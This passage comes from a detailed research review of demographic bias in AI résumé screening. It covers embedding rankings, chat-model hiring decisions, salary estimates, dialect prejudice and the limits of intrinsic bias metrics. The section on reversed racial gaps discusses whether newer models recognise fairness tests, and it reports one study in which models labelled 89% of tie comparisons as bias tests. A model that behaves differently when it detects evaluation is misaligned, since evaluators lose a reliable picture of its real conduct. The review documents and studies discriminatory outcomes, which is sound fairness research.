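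Stereotypes about particular jobs do not explain these results well. The models favored female names in some tests for engineers, although women make up only 15.4% of that occupation in the United States. Wilson and Caliskan found no match between the models' preferences and the make-up of each workforce, and suggest that the models treat White and male as defaults in every occupation.

### Shares of tests are not sizes of gaps

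The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which the models favoured White names, not the share of places that White candidates won. A test counts the same whether the gap was large or barely detectable. The figure is easy to misread in the University of Washington's press release *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants’ names* (2024), which says that the models favoured White names "85% of the time". Wilson and Caliskan's later account for the Brookings Institution, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (2025), says that Black men's résumés "were selected only 14.8% of the time" when compared with Black women's, which is also a share of tests.

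The original paper, including its appendix, shows the differences in selection rates only on charts, without giving the numbers. Readers can still estimate how small a gap could have counted as statistically significant. When two groups of equal size compete for *n* places, the difference is significant under the usual test if the numbers selected from each group differ by more than about 1.96 × √*n*.

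The teachers' résumés were the smallest set. Twenty résumés under 80 names make 1,600 versions, and a tenth of these, 160, were selected for each job description. With 160 selections, a split of 93 to 67 is significant, which is an impact ratio of 0.72. If the researchers pooled the selections for all 52 teaching job descriptions, as the total of only 27 tests suggests, there were 8,320 selections, and a split of 51.1% to 48.9% would be significant, an impact ratio of 0.96. With the same pooling for accountants, the largest set, a split of 50.3% to 49.7% would be significant.

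The average similarity scores also suggest that some gaps were small. According to the appendix, White men's résumés had significantly higher average similarity than Black men's in only four of the nine occupations, although every selection test favored White men. Small differences could still matter because the scores were close together. Résumés from the right occupation averaged only 0.0437 higher than résumés from the wrong one.

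One of the reported shares, 8.6%, doesn't correspond to a whole number of the 27 tests. Most of the others do: 85.1% is 23 tests, with the last digit cut off, and 51.9% is 14. The percentages might combine results from three different cut-offs, since the paper mentions results "at any threshold" and seven out of 81 is 8.6%. But the paper also says that Black names had the advantage with only one model and in only two occupations, which would allow at most six out of 81. Two out of 27, or 7.4%, would fit that description better. The discrepancy makes little difference to the main finding.

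### Common names and rare names

For the main tests, Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that appeared about 5.5 times as often as the Black names in DOLMA, a large public collection of text, to reflect the relative sizes of the two populations in the United States. When they repeated the race tests with White names that were about as common as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

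The reversal suggests that much of the original preference was for familiar names rather than White ones. A model's training text contains "John" hundreds of millions of times and "Latrice" perhaps tens of thousands, so the model may represent a résumé with the rarer name less well. The loss would still fall mainly on Black applicants, because their names are rarer in that text. In the terms used above, the cause would be under-representation rather than stereotyping.

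Name frequency can't explain all of the results. The Black women's names listed in the appendix were rarer than the Black men's, with a median of about 500,000 appearances against 1.8 million. The women's names still had the advantage in two thirds of the tests comparing the two groups. The Black men's list includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, so some of the men's disadvantage could come from the names' associations with a religion or national origin.

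The second set of White names differs from the first in more than frequency. It includes Ethel, Mildred, Timmy and Scotty, which may suggest an applicant's age or class, and it lists Elmer as a woman's name. The counts also include every use of a word, not just its use as a name. May appears 281 million times largely because it is a month and a verb, and Hope, Grant and Virginia also have other meanings. A better test would match names by the age and class they suggest and by how often they are used as names, then check whether any difference between races remained.

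Names also affected the rankings more when the résumés contained less other text, though not always in the same direction. When Wilson and Caliskan cut the résumés down to a name and a job title, the share of gender tests with a significant difference rose from 63% to 85.2%, and all of the increase came from tests favouring women. For race, the share of tests favouring White names fell to 62.9%, while the share favouring Black names rose to 33.3%.

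### Candidates who drop out after any small change

In *Small Changes, Large Consequences*, Seshadri, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the same selection test to four commercial embedding models, two from OpenAI and one each from Cohere and Mistral. They used job advertisements from LinkedIn and 525 synthetic résumés, with 100 first names for each of the four groups.

The favoured group depended on the model. Among the top 10% of résumés, White women were the largest group in 48% of cases with Cohere's model, and Black men were the largest in 4%. With Mistral's model, White men were the largest group in 73% of cases and White women in 5%. An employer who switched suppliers could therefore change which applicants were at a disadvantage.

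Seshadri and colleagues also found significantly uneven selection in an average of 3.66% of job advertisements when they tested each one separately, but the figure rose to 30.68% when they pooled the advertisements for each occupation. They attribute the rise mostly to the pooled test having more data, which made it more sensitive, and not to a change in the selections. The number of significant results among Wilson and Caliskan's 27 tests also depends partly on how much data each test used.

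They therefore measured this more directly by taking the five highest-ranked résumés for a job, changing each name to one from another group, and checking whether the résumé stayed in the top five. On average, 46% dropped out. When the test used the top 100 instead, more than 12% still dropped out with every model. Changing the gender of the name had about the same effect as changing the race.

Many of the résumés that dropped out after a change of race or gender would have dropped out anyway. The researchers also swapped one White woman's name for another, introduced ten typing errors, or replaced line breaks with spaces, and these changes sometimes moved résumés as much as a change of race or gender did. Losing an interview over a line break is unfair, but it could happen to applicants from any group. A test shows an allocational harm to a group only if its members lose places more often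 than others do, by more than this sensitivity to small edits would produce.

### Whether training on recruitment data makes it worse

These tests used off-the-shelf models, but companies often train such models further on their own records. *Bias in Bios* gives reason to worry about this further training, because its classifiers learned to use gender from gender-imbalanced examples.

*ConFit v2* (2025) reports a small test of how gender information in training résumés affects a model that matches résumés with jobs. The researchers had originally removed gender from the résumés. Putting it back into the training data widened the gap between men and women in the rankings by about 10%, or by about 6% with a training method that used harder examples, in which the rejected résumés looked nearly as suitable as the accepted ones. Men had written 72% of the training résumés. Stating gender was optional,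 however, so the change affected only about 15% of the résumés.

In *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, Yadav (2026) tested six embedding models on the 2019 biographies. For each of the 28 occupations, Yadav calculated the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies and treated a lower average as a sign of more bias. Further training with knowledge distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's outputs, lowered the average from 0.776 to 0.599. Training a model to tell relevant documents from irrelevant ones had no significant effect.

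The distillation result is weaker than it looks because training could make men's and women's biographies less similar just by spreading all biographies further apart. When Yadav adjusted for the overall shape of the vector space, the difference became unstable and in some cases reversed. The study also did not rank candidates for jobs, so even a stable difference would not show who loses an interview.

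In an early version of the analysis, Yadav compared every man with every woman in an occupation and treated each of the resulting pairs, up to 290 million, as a separate observation. This made a difference of only 0.0046 between two models appear overwhelmingly statistically significant. The pairs were not independent, because each biography appeared in thousands of them, so Yadav instead compared the models across the 28 occupations. Wilson and Caliskan's selections overlap in a similar way. The same 80 names recur on every résumé, so a few unusual names could influence many of the tests.

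### A 2026 test of an applicant tracking system

Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, tested a ranking process like the one at ManpowerGroup described above. They ranked 100 synthetic candidates for each of five jobs. The baseline version of every candidate was a young man with a French name who lived near the job, spoke only French and had no disability. A chat model wrote nine other versions of each candidate with the same qualifications, such as an older woman with a disability.

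Average similarity scores rose by only 0.0013 to 0.0074, depending on the version. The order changed more. Candidates moved by an average of 4.3 to 5.3 places, and 84% to 92% of the top ten stayed on the shortlist, so about one person in each shortlist changed. The researchers applied nine measures to the baseline and each of the nine versions. Of the 90 results, 86 passed, none failed and four needed investigation. Three of the four concerned the general quality of the ranking, including the baseline's. The fourth concerned the version for the older woman with a disability, where the average move of 5.3 places exceeded the researchers' limit of five.

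The test ranked the 100 older women with disabilities only against each other, not against the 100 young men, so the top-ten results are less reassuring than they sound. If the model had lowered every woman's score by the same amount, the same ten women would have come out on top. Only the comparison of average scores could reveal such a penalty, and it showed a slight advantage for the women instead. The paper calls the shares of the top ten that kept their places "impact ratios", but they don't compare the selection rates of two groups.

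Each version also changed at least two traits at once, so the test can't separate the effect of gender from that of age, distance, language or disability. The researchers also didn't measure how far candidates would have moved if the chat model had rewritten their résumés without changing their identity. Seshadri and colleagues found that such a comparison can make a large difference. Yashwant and colleagues ran the test once, have not published the data or code, and present the results as a worked example rather than an assessment of any system in use.

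### Masculine and feminine endings in five languages

The freelance marketplace Malt published a dataset that avoids several of these problems. *A Taxonomy-Driven Synthetic Dataset for Retrieval Effectiveness and Fairness Evaluation in Hiring* (Jouanneau, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2026) describes its 4,019 synthetic profiles in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. For 669 of them, the researchers made a twin that differed only in grammatical gender, so that "un consultant expérimenté" became "une consultante expérimentée". Someone on the team checked every twin.

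The researchers used eleven open embedding models to rank the profiles against 200 project descriptions and 200 short searches. They ranked each twin separately against the same competitors, so only the gendered words could cause a difference in rank. This study changed the gender in the candidate's profile, whereas García-Sardiña and colleagues, in the Spanish lawyer example above, changed it in the search term.

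Every model ranked the masculine and feminine versions of a résumé almost identically in English and Dutch, but the rankings often differed more in the other three languages. The table gives results for four of the models with project descriptions. Overlap is the share of cases in which both versions reached the top ten, out of those in which at least one did. Direction runs from −1, where the masculine version always ranks higher, to 1, where the feminine version does.

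| Model | French overlap | French direction | Spanish overlap | Spanish direction | German overlap | German direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 (base) | 0.20 | −0.99 | 0.41 | −0.98 | 0.25 | −0.97 |
| Nomic Embed v2 | 0.42 | −0.82 | 0.44 | −0.78 | 0.74 | −0.70 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | 0.83 | −0.22 | 0.80 | −0.21 | 0.72 | −0.46 |
| Arctic Embed v2 (large) | 0.74 | −0.04 | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.73 | −0.10 |

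With the E5 model, switching a French profile between masculine and feminine moved it by an average of 525 places. Most of that movement was too far down the list for a recruiter to notice, but some of it affected the top ten. In four out of five cases where one version of a profile reached the top ten, the other did not (an overlap of 0.20), and the masculine version nearly always ranked higher.

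Jouanneau and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models place feminine job titles further from their English translations than masculine titles. A woman who uses the feminine title, as is normal in French, could therefore rank lower in any occupation, whether or not the model associates the job with men. If so, the problem is more like the effect of rare names in Wilson and Caliskan's study than the gender stereotypes about nurses and programmers in early word-embedding research.

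The near-perfect results in English are weak evidence of fairness. English twins often differ by only a few pronouns, and they have no names, the signal the American tests relied on. The profiles are also synthetic and mostly for white-collar technology work. There were only about 134 twins per language, and few of them can have reached a top ten, so the overlap figures may rest on a few cases. Results also varied with the type of search. In French and Spanish, Qwen3 slightly favoured feminine profiles when the search was short and masculine ones when it was a full project description.

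Arctic Embed v2 was the best of the eleven models at finding suitable candidates and had little overall preference for either gender, so employers may not have to accept worse matches to avoid favouring men. But the model's Spanish overlap was only 0.53, so in nearly half the cases where one twin reached the top ten, the other did not. Men and women could rank about equally as groups while individual candidates still dropped out of the top ten because of a word ending.

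## What tests of chat models as résumé screeners found

Chat models can decide whether to interview a candidate, while embedding models can only measure how similar a résumé is to a job description, so tests of chat models come closer to measuring allocational harm. In the largest test, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, favoured White and male names, while newer models mostly treated names about equally or slightly favoured Black and female ones. But other tests found that newer models still rate people as less hireable for writing in African American English, and that some estimate lower salaries for women.

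### Yes or no, a score, or a ranking

An employer can ask a chat model to accept or reject each candidate, score each one, or rank several. Suppose two candidates are equally qualified and the model very slightly favors the first one's name. If both are well above the bar, the model accepts both. It may also give both 4 out of 5, because the preference is too small to change a score by a whole point. But a ranking without ties has to put someone first, and the slight preference could decide the order every time. The ranking test would then show the largest possible gap between the two candidates, while the other two tests would show none.

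The gap between groups in yes-or-no answers also depends on how many candidates the model accepts. A name can change only close decisions, and a model that accepts nearly everyone makes few close decisions. Rankings have a different weakness, since a model may favour the candidate listed first in the prompt.

### How human employers respond to names

Economists use paired-résumé tests to measure discrimination by human employers. In the best-known test, from 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under distinctively Black or White names. Résumés with White names received 50% more callbacks, according to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026). The callback rate was about 6.5% for Black names and about 3.2 percentage points higher for White names, an impact ratio of 0.67.

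In a much larger experiment, reported in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. Gao and colleagues cite a reduction of 1.6 points for the same experiment, after adjusting for employer and occupation.

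The racial gap varied a lot between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. Men and women had similar reply rates on average, but the gender gap varied even more (a standard deviation of 2.7 points), so some companies favoured men and others women.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao and colleagues told chat models to act as hiring managers and answer "yes" or "no" to offering a candidate a phone interview. They took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each, or 24,024 pairs in all. The candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in name. To test for gender bias, the researchers compared men and women of the same race, which gave 48,048 pairs.

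The table shows the selection gaps in percentage points. A positive number means White or male names were selected more often, and "ns" marks a gap that is not statistically significant. The share accepted comes from the race test.

| Model | Accepted | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 (ns) | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
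| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03 (ns) |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 (ns) | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 58% | −0.40 | no result |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 (ns) | +0.11 (ns) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
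| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, was the only model that significantly favoured White names and the only one that significantly favoured men. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no significant racial gap. Ten of the 12 later models with gender results favoured women. Three of the smallest gaps (Gemini's and Grok's for race, and Gemma's for gender) are no longer significant after a correction for the number of models tested.

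GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap is about the same size as the human one in percentage points, but much smaller in proportion. Because the model accepted 91% of candidates, the impact ratio for Black names was about 0.98. The gap looks larger in rejections, since the model rejected Black names about a quarter more often than White names. The largest gap in the table is Claude 3 Haiku's preference for women. That model accepted only a quarter of candidates, so the impact ratio for men was about 0.79.

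An average gap near zero can also hide many changed decisions. GPT-oss-120b accepted only the White candidate in 1,382 pairs and only the Black candidate in 1,421. These nearly cancel out in the average, but together they make up 12% of all pairs. Roughly 45% of the model's acceptances went to a candidate whose otherwise identical counterpart it rejected. Gemma 4 31B had a significant gap in favour of Black names, yet it treated the two candidates differently in only 2% of pairs. Some of these differences may be random, because chat models can answer the same question differently even at their most predictable setting, and the paper reports no test that sent the same profile twice.

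### How far the reversal extends

The finding applies to a narrow task. The jobs were all entry-level, and the models received only the employer, job title, location and date of each advertisement. All the models were given the same prompt and had to answer in one word. Gao and colleagues also switched off reasoning in the GPT-5 family, so those models could not generate intermediate reasoning about the application before answering.

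Turning on a model's reasoning can shrink the gap, and adding detail to the prompt can widen it. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked two newer models to rate applications from 1 to 5. With reasoning off, applications with Black names scored 0.075 points higher than those with White names. With reasoning on, the difference fell to 0.009. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Karvonen and Marks in which adding realistic hiring details produced gaps of up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and female candidates.

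The race results also combine men and women. A model that penalised Black men and favoured Black women could show little racial gap overall, as the embedding tests of Wilson and Caliskan suggest. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which a chat model showed this kind of pattern when scoring about 361,000 résumés. Women scored higher than men, and Black men scored lower.

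Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from post-training, in which developers use examples and human ratings to adjust the responses of a model already trained on large amounts of text. In their account, early post-training pushed models past equal treatment, and later methods brought them closer to it. OpenAI's models fit this account, with racial gaps of +2.12, −0.61 and −0.14 in order of release. But the study did not compare any model before and after post-training. The difference it found between generations also depends heavily on GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model tested from before 2024.

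Another explanation is that newer models have learned to recognise tests of this kind, because the names came from the two human experiments and the 2004 one is famous. Vohra and Ravikiran found some evidence against this when they showed five newer models the prompts those models had been given earlier and asked what each prompt had been for. The models did not describe any of the single applications as a fairness test. However, those applications used less famous names, so the result may not apply to the names from the human experiments.

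### When the model has to rank people

Bloomberg ran the best-known ranking test in early 2024. According to Bloomberg's *2024 openai gpt hiring racial discrimination*, the code for the investigation, the reporters asked OpenAI's model to rank eight nearly identical résumés thousands of times, using hundreds of names and four jobs. If the rankings were unbiased, each résumé would come first 12.5% of the time. For a financial analyst job, names distinctive of Black Americans were the least likely to come first, as The Business of Fashion reported, while names distinctive of Asian women and White men typically did better.

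FlowingData's *Racial bias in OpenAI GPT resume rankings* (2024) quotes Bloomberg's conclusion that the gaps in GPT's rankings were large enough to fail benchmarks used to assess job discrimination. In *Refuting Bloomberg's analysis*, Aline Lerner of the interview-practice company interviewing.io disputed Bloomberg's statistics and argued that ChatGPT was bad at recruiting but not racist.

The model was GPT-3.5, which also favoured White names in the yes-or-no test above. The difference in severity is probably due partly to the task, because choosing one person out of eight is much stricter than accepting 91% of candidates, and stricter cut-offs tend to lower the impact ratio.

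Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues (2026) compared scoring and ranking more directly in *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring*. They tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the freelance marketplace Malt uses. They matched 10,800 invented profiles of French software developers with 16 project descriptions and asked the model for a score out of 10. Compared with a European man's name, a European woman's name or an Arabic man's name changed the average score by at most 0.002 points. Having too little experience lowered it by 2.25 points.

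The names mattered more when the model ranked three profiles at a time. The researchers call this result preliminary. They compared only the absolute size of each effect, so the result doesn't show which group gained. The comparison is also hard to check because the ranking prompt in their appendix is a copy of the scoring prompt.

The same researchers repeated the scoring test with writers of search-engine content, an occupation in which most of Malt's freelancers are women. This time the model gave significantly lower scores to women's names and slightly higher scores to Arabic men's names. If the model had followed a stereotype linking the job with women, it would have scored women's names higher. Stereotypes about particular jobs also failed to explain many of the gaps found in tests of text vectors.

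Vohra and Ravikiran tested all three formats on the same applications. Martin Lukk's earlier study of charitable aid had found that chat models favoured minority applicants in ratings but penalised some of them in rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran did not find this pattern in hiring when they gave 12 base résumés under 40 different names to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Shortlisting rates for Black and White names differed by 0.2 percentage points. The models rated résumés with Black names 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In rankings of four people, any average disadvantage for Black names was probably no more than about 0.05 places.

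When four candidates had identical résumés and different names, the models ranked them all equal every time. This is weak evidence of fairness, because the models also tied candidates who differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, and described 89% of these comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The estimate of 0.05 places therefore comes from résumés of varying quality, which hid the purpose of the test. The prompt also allowed ties, which an employer with one vacancy can't accept.

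The first candidate in the list gained 0.11 places on average, roughly twice the size of any race or gender difference in the rankings, although the data were too imprecise to establish that the position effect was larger. This effect would disadvantage a group whose members tended to appear later in the list, for example because an embedding model that favored another group had already sorted the candidates.

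### Salaries and descriptions

A model that accepts women slightly more often may still recommend paying them less. Keita and colleagues made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept the work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated salaries in two roles, recruiter and senior hiring expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the estimates were higher for the men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

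When acting as a recruiter, GPT-4o-mini estimated salaries that were $899 higher on average for the men's versions of the résumés. The same model favoured women by 1.85 percentage points in the yes-or-no test. Both results can be correct because the two tests measure different things. In its salary estimates, the model might be predicting what employers pay men and women. That would be a poor basis for a job offer, even if it reasonably describes an unequal labour market.

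Besides using different names, the résumés described men as "decisive" or "technical" and women as "empathetic" or "understanding", to match the way people often describe them. To separate the effects, the researchers gave 300 résumés the same descriptions and changed only the name, title (such as "Mr") and pronouns. Men still received higher salary estimates in three of four models in the recruiter role, but in only one of four in the senior role. When the descriptions changed, the "male" wording received higher estimates in all eight combinations of model and role. Much of the salary gap therefore came from words that a woman or her referee might use to describe her.

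### Models that cannot tell candidates apart

A screener can treat groups equally because it judges all candidates poorly. In *Fairness Is Not Enough*, Webster (2025) tested eight public AI services, some in both fast and slow versions, on résumés for three jobs. The names suggested Black, Hispanic or White men and women, and a version without a name served as the baseline.

The differences had no consistent direction. For a human resources job, the fast version of Mistral's LeChat scored White men 6.3 points out of 100 below the nameless résumé. The slow version of Gemini scored Black men 6.4 points below it for the same job, but this difference was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. When the candidate was weak, the fast version of Gemini scored every group 8 to 24 points below the nameless résumé. Comparing only Black and White names would have missed much of this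 drop, because both groups' scores fell.

The fast version of Grok looked almost perfectly neutral on the two stronger résumés. But when Webster submitted the résumés for the wrong jobs, Grok scored the candidates for a human resources post almost the same: 92 for the person whose résumé matched the job, 92 for a bank's call-centre manager and 89 for a finance manager. ChatGPT's fast version gave the same three people 83, 61 and 24. Grok's scores varied little between groups partly because they varied little between candidates, so an employer would have needed another way to choose.

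GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap for race or gender in the tests by Gao and colleagues, but this result should be read with caution. The model accepted 78% of candidates in the race test, so most of the selection would still have to be done by someone else. The tests also did not measure whether the models accepted the right candidates.

### Dialect, which a name test cannot detect

A name test changes only the name on a résumé, so it can't detect a penalty for how a person writes. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for such a penalty with African American English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. They used 2,019 tweets in the dialect with translations into standard American English, and a second set of unmatched tweets. One pair began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream"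 and "I am so happy when I wake up from a bad dream".

The researchers put each tweet into a prompt that never mentioned race, such as "a person who says … tends to be", and measured how likely the model was to continue with a given word. They then compared the probabilities for the two dialects. If "lazy" was more likely after a tweet in African American English, the model associated the dialect with laziness.

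"AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect" tested 12 versions of five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The models associated speakers of African American English with stereotypes more negative than any about African Americans that researchers had recorded from Americans since 1933. When asked directly about African Americans, the same models gave much more positive answers. Tests with Appalachian English and with noisy text suggested that a general bias against dialects or errors could not fully explain the results.

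The models also matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. They associated the dialect least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of the association accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

Hofmann and colleagues describe the negative portrayal as a representational harm and the job results as evidence of allocational harm. The second description goes beyond what the experiment tested, because the models guessed jobs from tweets and did not assess applications. The results would matter most for tools that read applicants' own writing, such as cover letters or the social-media posts the researchers mention.

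Later tests found the same prejudice in newer models. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) gave 19 models short self-introductions in both dialects. All 19 judged the writers in African American English less hireable, answering "yes" to the hiring question about 30 percentage points less often on average. The gap was statistically significant for 14 of the models. The test used only 15 pairs of introductions, and the researcher added features of the dialect systematically. Since Hofmann and colleagues found that texts with more of these features evoked stronger stereotypes, applicants who use only a few might face a smaller penalty.

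Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked three models to rate the matched tweets for traits such as intelligence and politeness. The models favoured standard English when they saw each tweet alone, and the gaps mostly grew when they saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average gap grew by about half. Some other versions of Llama did not show this increase consistently. Ranking written applications against each other could therefore disadvantage speakers of the dialect more than scoring them separately would. This could happen even with models that show little racial gap when they rank by name, like those Vohra and Ravikiran tested.

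Models may penalize a dialect partly for its low prestige, as well as for its association with race. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) tested ten models on housing questions. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, the variety that Nigerian institutions use, did better than standard American English when the models judged tenants, but worse when they judged roommates. No one has tested whether employers' tools would treat the Nigerian varieties the same way.

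### Stereotypes behind a reversed decision

If a chat model accepts applicants with Black names slightly more often than those with White names, that is good evidence that Black names do not reduce an applicant's chances in that task. It also counts against the idea that stereotypes in training text must lead to fewer interviews. But it is weak evidence that the model no longer associates Black people with negative traits, because post-training could have corrected the hiring answer without changing those associations.

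Törnberg had 19 models answer yes-or-no questions about the people in 211 short biographies, changing only the names. All 19 rated people with Black names more hireable than people with White names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But 18 also rated people with Black names less self-disciplined, by an average of 6 points, and seven of those gaps were significant. Eighteen rated them more aggressive, though by only about 1 point on average, and the difference was significant for just one model.

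Results for other groups were also mixed. Most models judged people with Asian names more intelligent, but less confident and less suited to leadership. Being judged more intelligent might help them when the hiring question is about an entry-level job, while the other judgements might hurt them when it is about a management job.

Hofmann and colleagues offer earlier evidence that training can change a model's open statements about a group without changing its hidden associations. They compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had also trained with human feedback. The favourability of the words the models openly associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05 on a scale from −2 to 2. For words associated with the dialect, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, which was not a significant change. The two models differ in other ways, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of human feedback.

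A persistent association may still have no effect on who gets an interview. When a model describes someone as less self-disciplined in one answer and more hireable in another, the first answer evidently did not determine the second. Researchers can test the link between associations and hiring decisions more directly with association tests on chat models and experiments that edit a model's internal representation of race or gender.

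The reversal can also cause allocational harm, since a White or male applicant who loses an interview because of their name is treated unfairly too. It also may not protect Black applicants who write in African American English. In Törnberg's tests, the dialect lowered the share of "yes" answers about ten times as much as a Black name raised it. The two tests used different texts, so their figures can't be added together, but testing names alone would have suggested that the models favoured Black applicants.

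## Whether a bias score predicts who is selected

Testing a hiring system for bias requires résumés, job descriptions and access to the system, while testing word vectors for stereotypes requires only a few lists of words. Researchers call the result of the second kind of test an intrinsic bias score, because it comes from testing the vectors or the model outside any application. An extrinsic bias score measures how differently an application treats groups, for example how much more often it recognises male surgeons than female ones.

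Studies since 2020 have found that intrinsic bias scores predict extrinsic ones only under narrow conditions, so developers usually can't rely on them to spot an unfair screening tool before anyone uses it on applicants. Even the average score that a model gives each group of candidates can be a poor predictor of who is shortlisted.

### The Word Embedding Association Test

*Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016) introduced the Word Embedding Association Test, the most widely used intrinsic score. The paper appeared in *Science* the next year as *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017). The test is modelled on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words into categories. People sort faster when the categories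 that share a label seem alike, such as flowers and pleasant things. The Word Embedding Association Test uses the cosine similarity between word vectors instead of sorting speed.

The test needs four lists of words. To test for a link between gender and careers, the researchers used male names (*X*), female names (*Y*), career words such as "salary" (*A*) and family words such as "wedding" (*B*). Each name *w* gets an association score:

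*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over *B*

A name scores above zero if it is closer, on average, to the career words than to the family words. The effect size then compares the two lists of names:

*d* = (average *s* over *X* − average *s* over *Y*) / (standard deviation of *s* over all the names)

The bias score runs from −2 to 2, and zero means no difference. To check whether a difference could be due to chance, the researchers divide the same names into two equal lists in every possible way and count how often the difference is larger than in the original lists.

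Caliskan-Islam and colleagues found an effect size of 1.81 for careers and family. They also tested the names from Bertrand and Mullainathan's 2004 résumé experiment and found that White names were closer than Black names to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. They treated closeness to pleasant words as a stand-in for an invitation to interview, which is a large assumption. Their pleasant words included "rainbow", "paradise" and "vacation", while a résumé search tool compares résumés with job descriptions, which rarely mention such things. The result is good evidence of racial prejudice in the vectors, but it doesn't show whether a search tool using them would rank White applicants higher for any particular job.

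The effect size also doesn't show how large an association is. Suppose two names on one list score 0.011 and 0.009, and two on the other score −0.009 and −0.011. The averages differ by 0.02, the standard deviation is about 0.01, and the effect size is 1.99, almost the maximum. If every score were ten times larger, the effect size would still be 1.99. A résumé's rank depends on the actual differences in similarity, so the smaller associations might leave the ranking unchanged while the larger ones reorder much of it.

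*A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) cites a 2019 proof that the test systematically overestimates bias. The test's results also depend on which words the researcher lists and how common those words are.

### Raising and lowering the bias in word vectors

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, checked whether the association test predicts bias in applications. They knew of no earlier work that had confirmed that it does, although many researchers were trying to make applications fairer by removing bias from vectors.

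The researchers needed many sets of vectors with different amounts of bias, so they changed the bias in two ways:

- **Before training**, they removed some sentences from the text. Dropping stereotypical sentences such as "She was a talented housekeeper" lowered the bias, and dropping sentences such as "He was a talented housekeeper" raised it. They removed less than 5% of the text.
- **After training**, they moved the vectors themselves. To lower the bias, an algorithm pushed "she" and "housekeeper" apart and pulled "she" and "analyst" together. To raise it, they did the reverse.

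They did this with two common methods of learning word vectors, word2vec and fastText. For each set of vectors, they calculated the association test's effect size, built an application on the vectors and measured the application's bias. (Their paper describes the test as comparing average similarities, but its printed formula uses the largest similarity to each list.)

One application identified whom a pronoun refers to. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", software that associates farmers with men may wrongly link "she" to the nurse. The other application detected hate speech in English and Spanish tweets. For both, the researchers compared groups on precision (the share of the software's positive answers that are right) and recall (the same measure as the true positive rate in the biography study above).

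No relationship held across all the experiments. The clearest was in the pronoun task, which had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but no significant correlation with fastText. In English hate speech detection, higher association scores went with larger recall gaps when the researchers had changed the vectors after training, but with smaller gaps when they had changed the text before training. The Spanish experiments had no positive correlation overall for bias against either women or migrants.

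The method of learning the vectors could change which group the detector served better. Before any changes to the bias, the detector's precision with fastText was 10 points higher for hate speech against men than for hate speech against women, but with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

Neither application selects job candidates, so the study can't rule out a relationship in hiring. But the pronoun task is about as favourable a case for finding one as a researcher could choose. It and the association test both use common career words, whereas a résumé contains much more than a pronoun and an occupation.

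### Matching what the two scores measure

Katô and Miyao objected that the two scores often measured different stereotypes. One standard association test measures whether vectors link boys with mathematics and girls with the arts. The pronoun task measures whether software associates physicians with men and secretaries with women. A weak correlation between the two scores might show only that one gender stereotype is a poor predictor of another.

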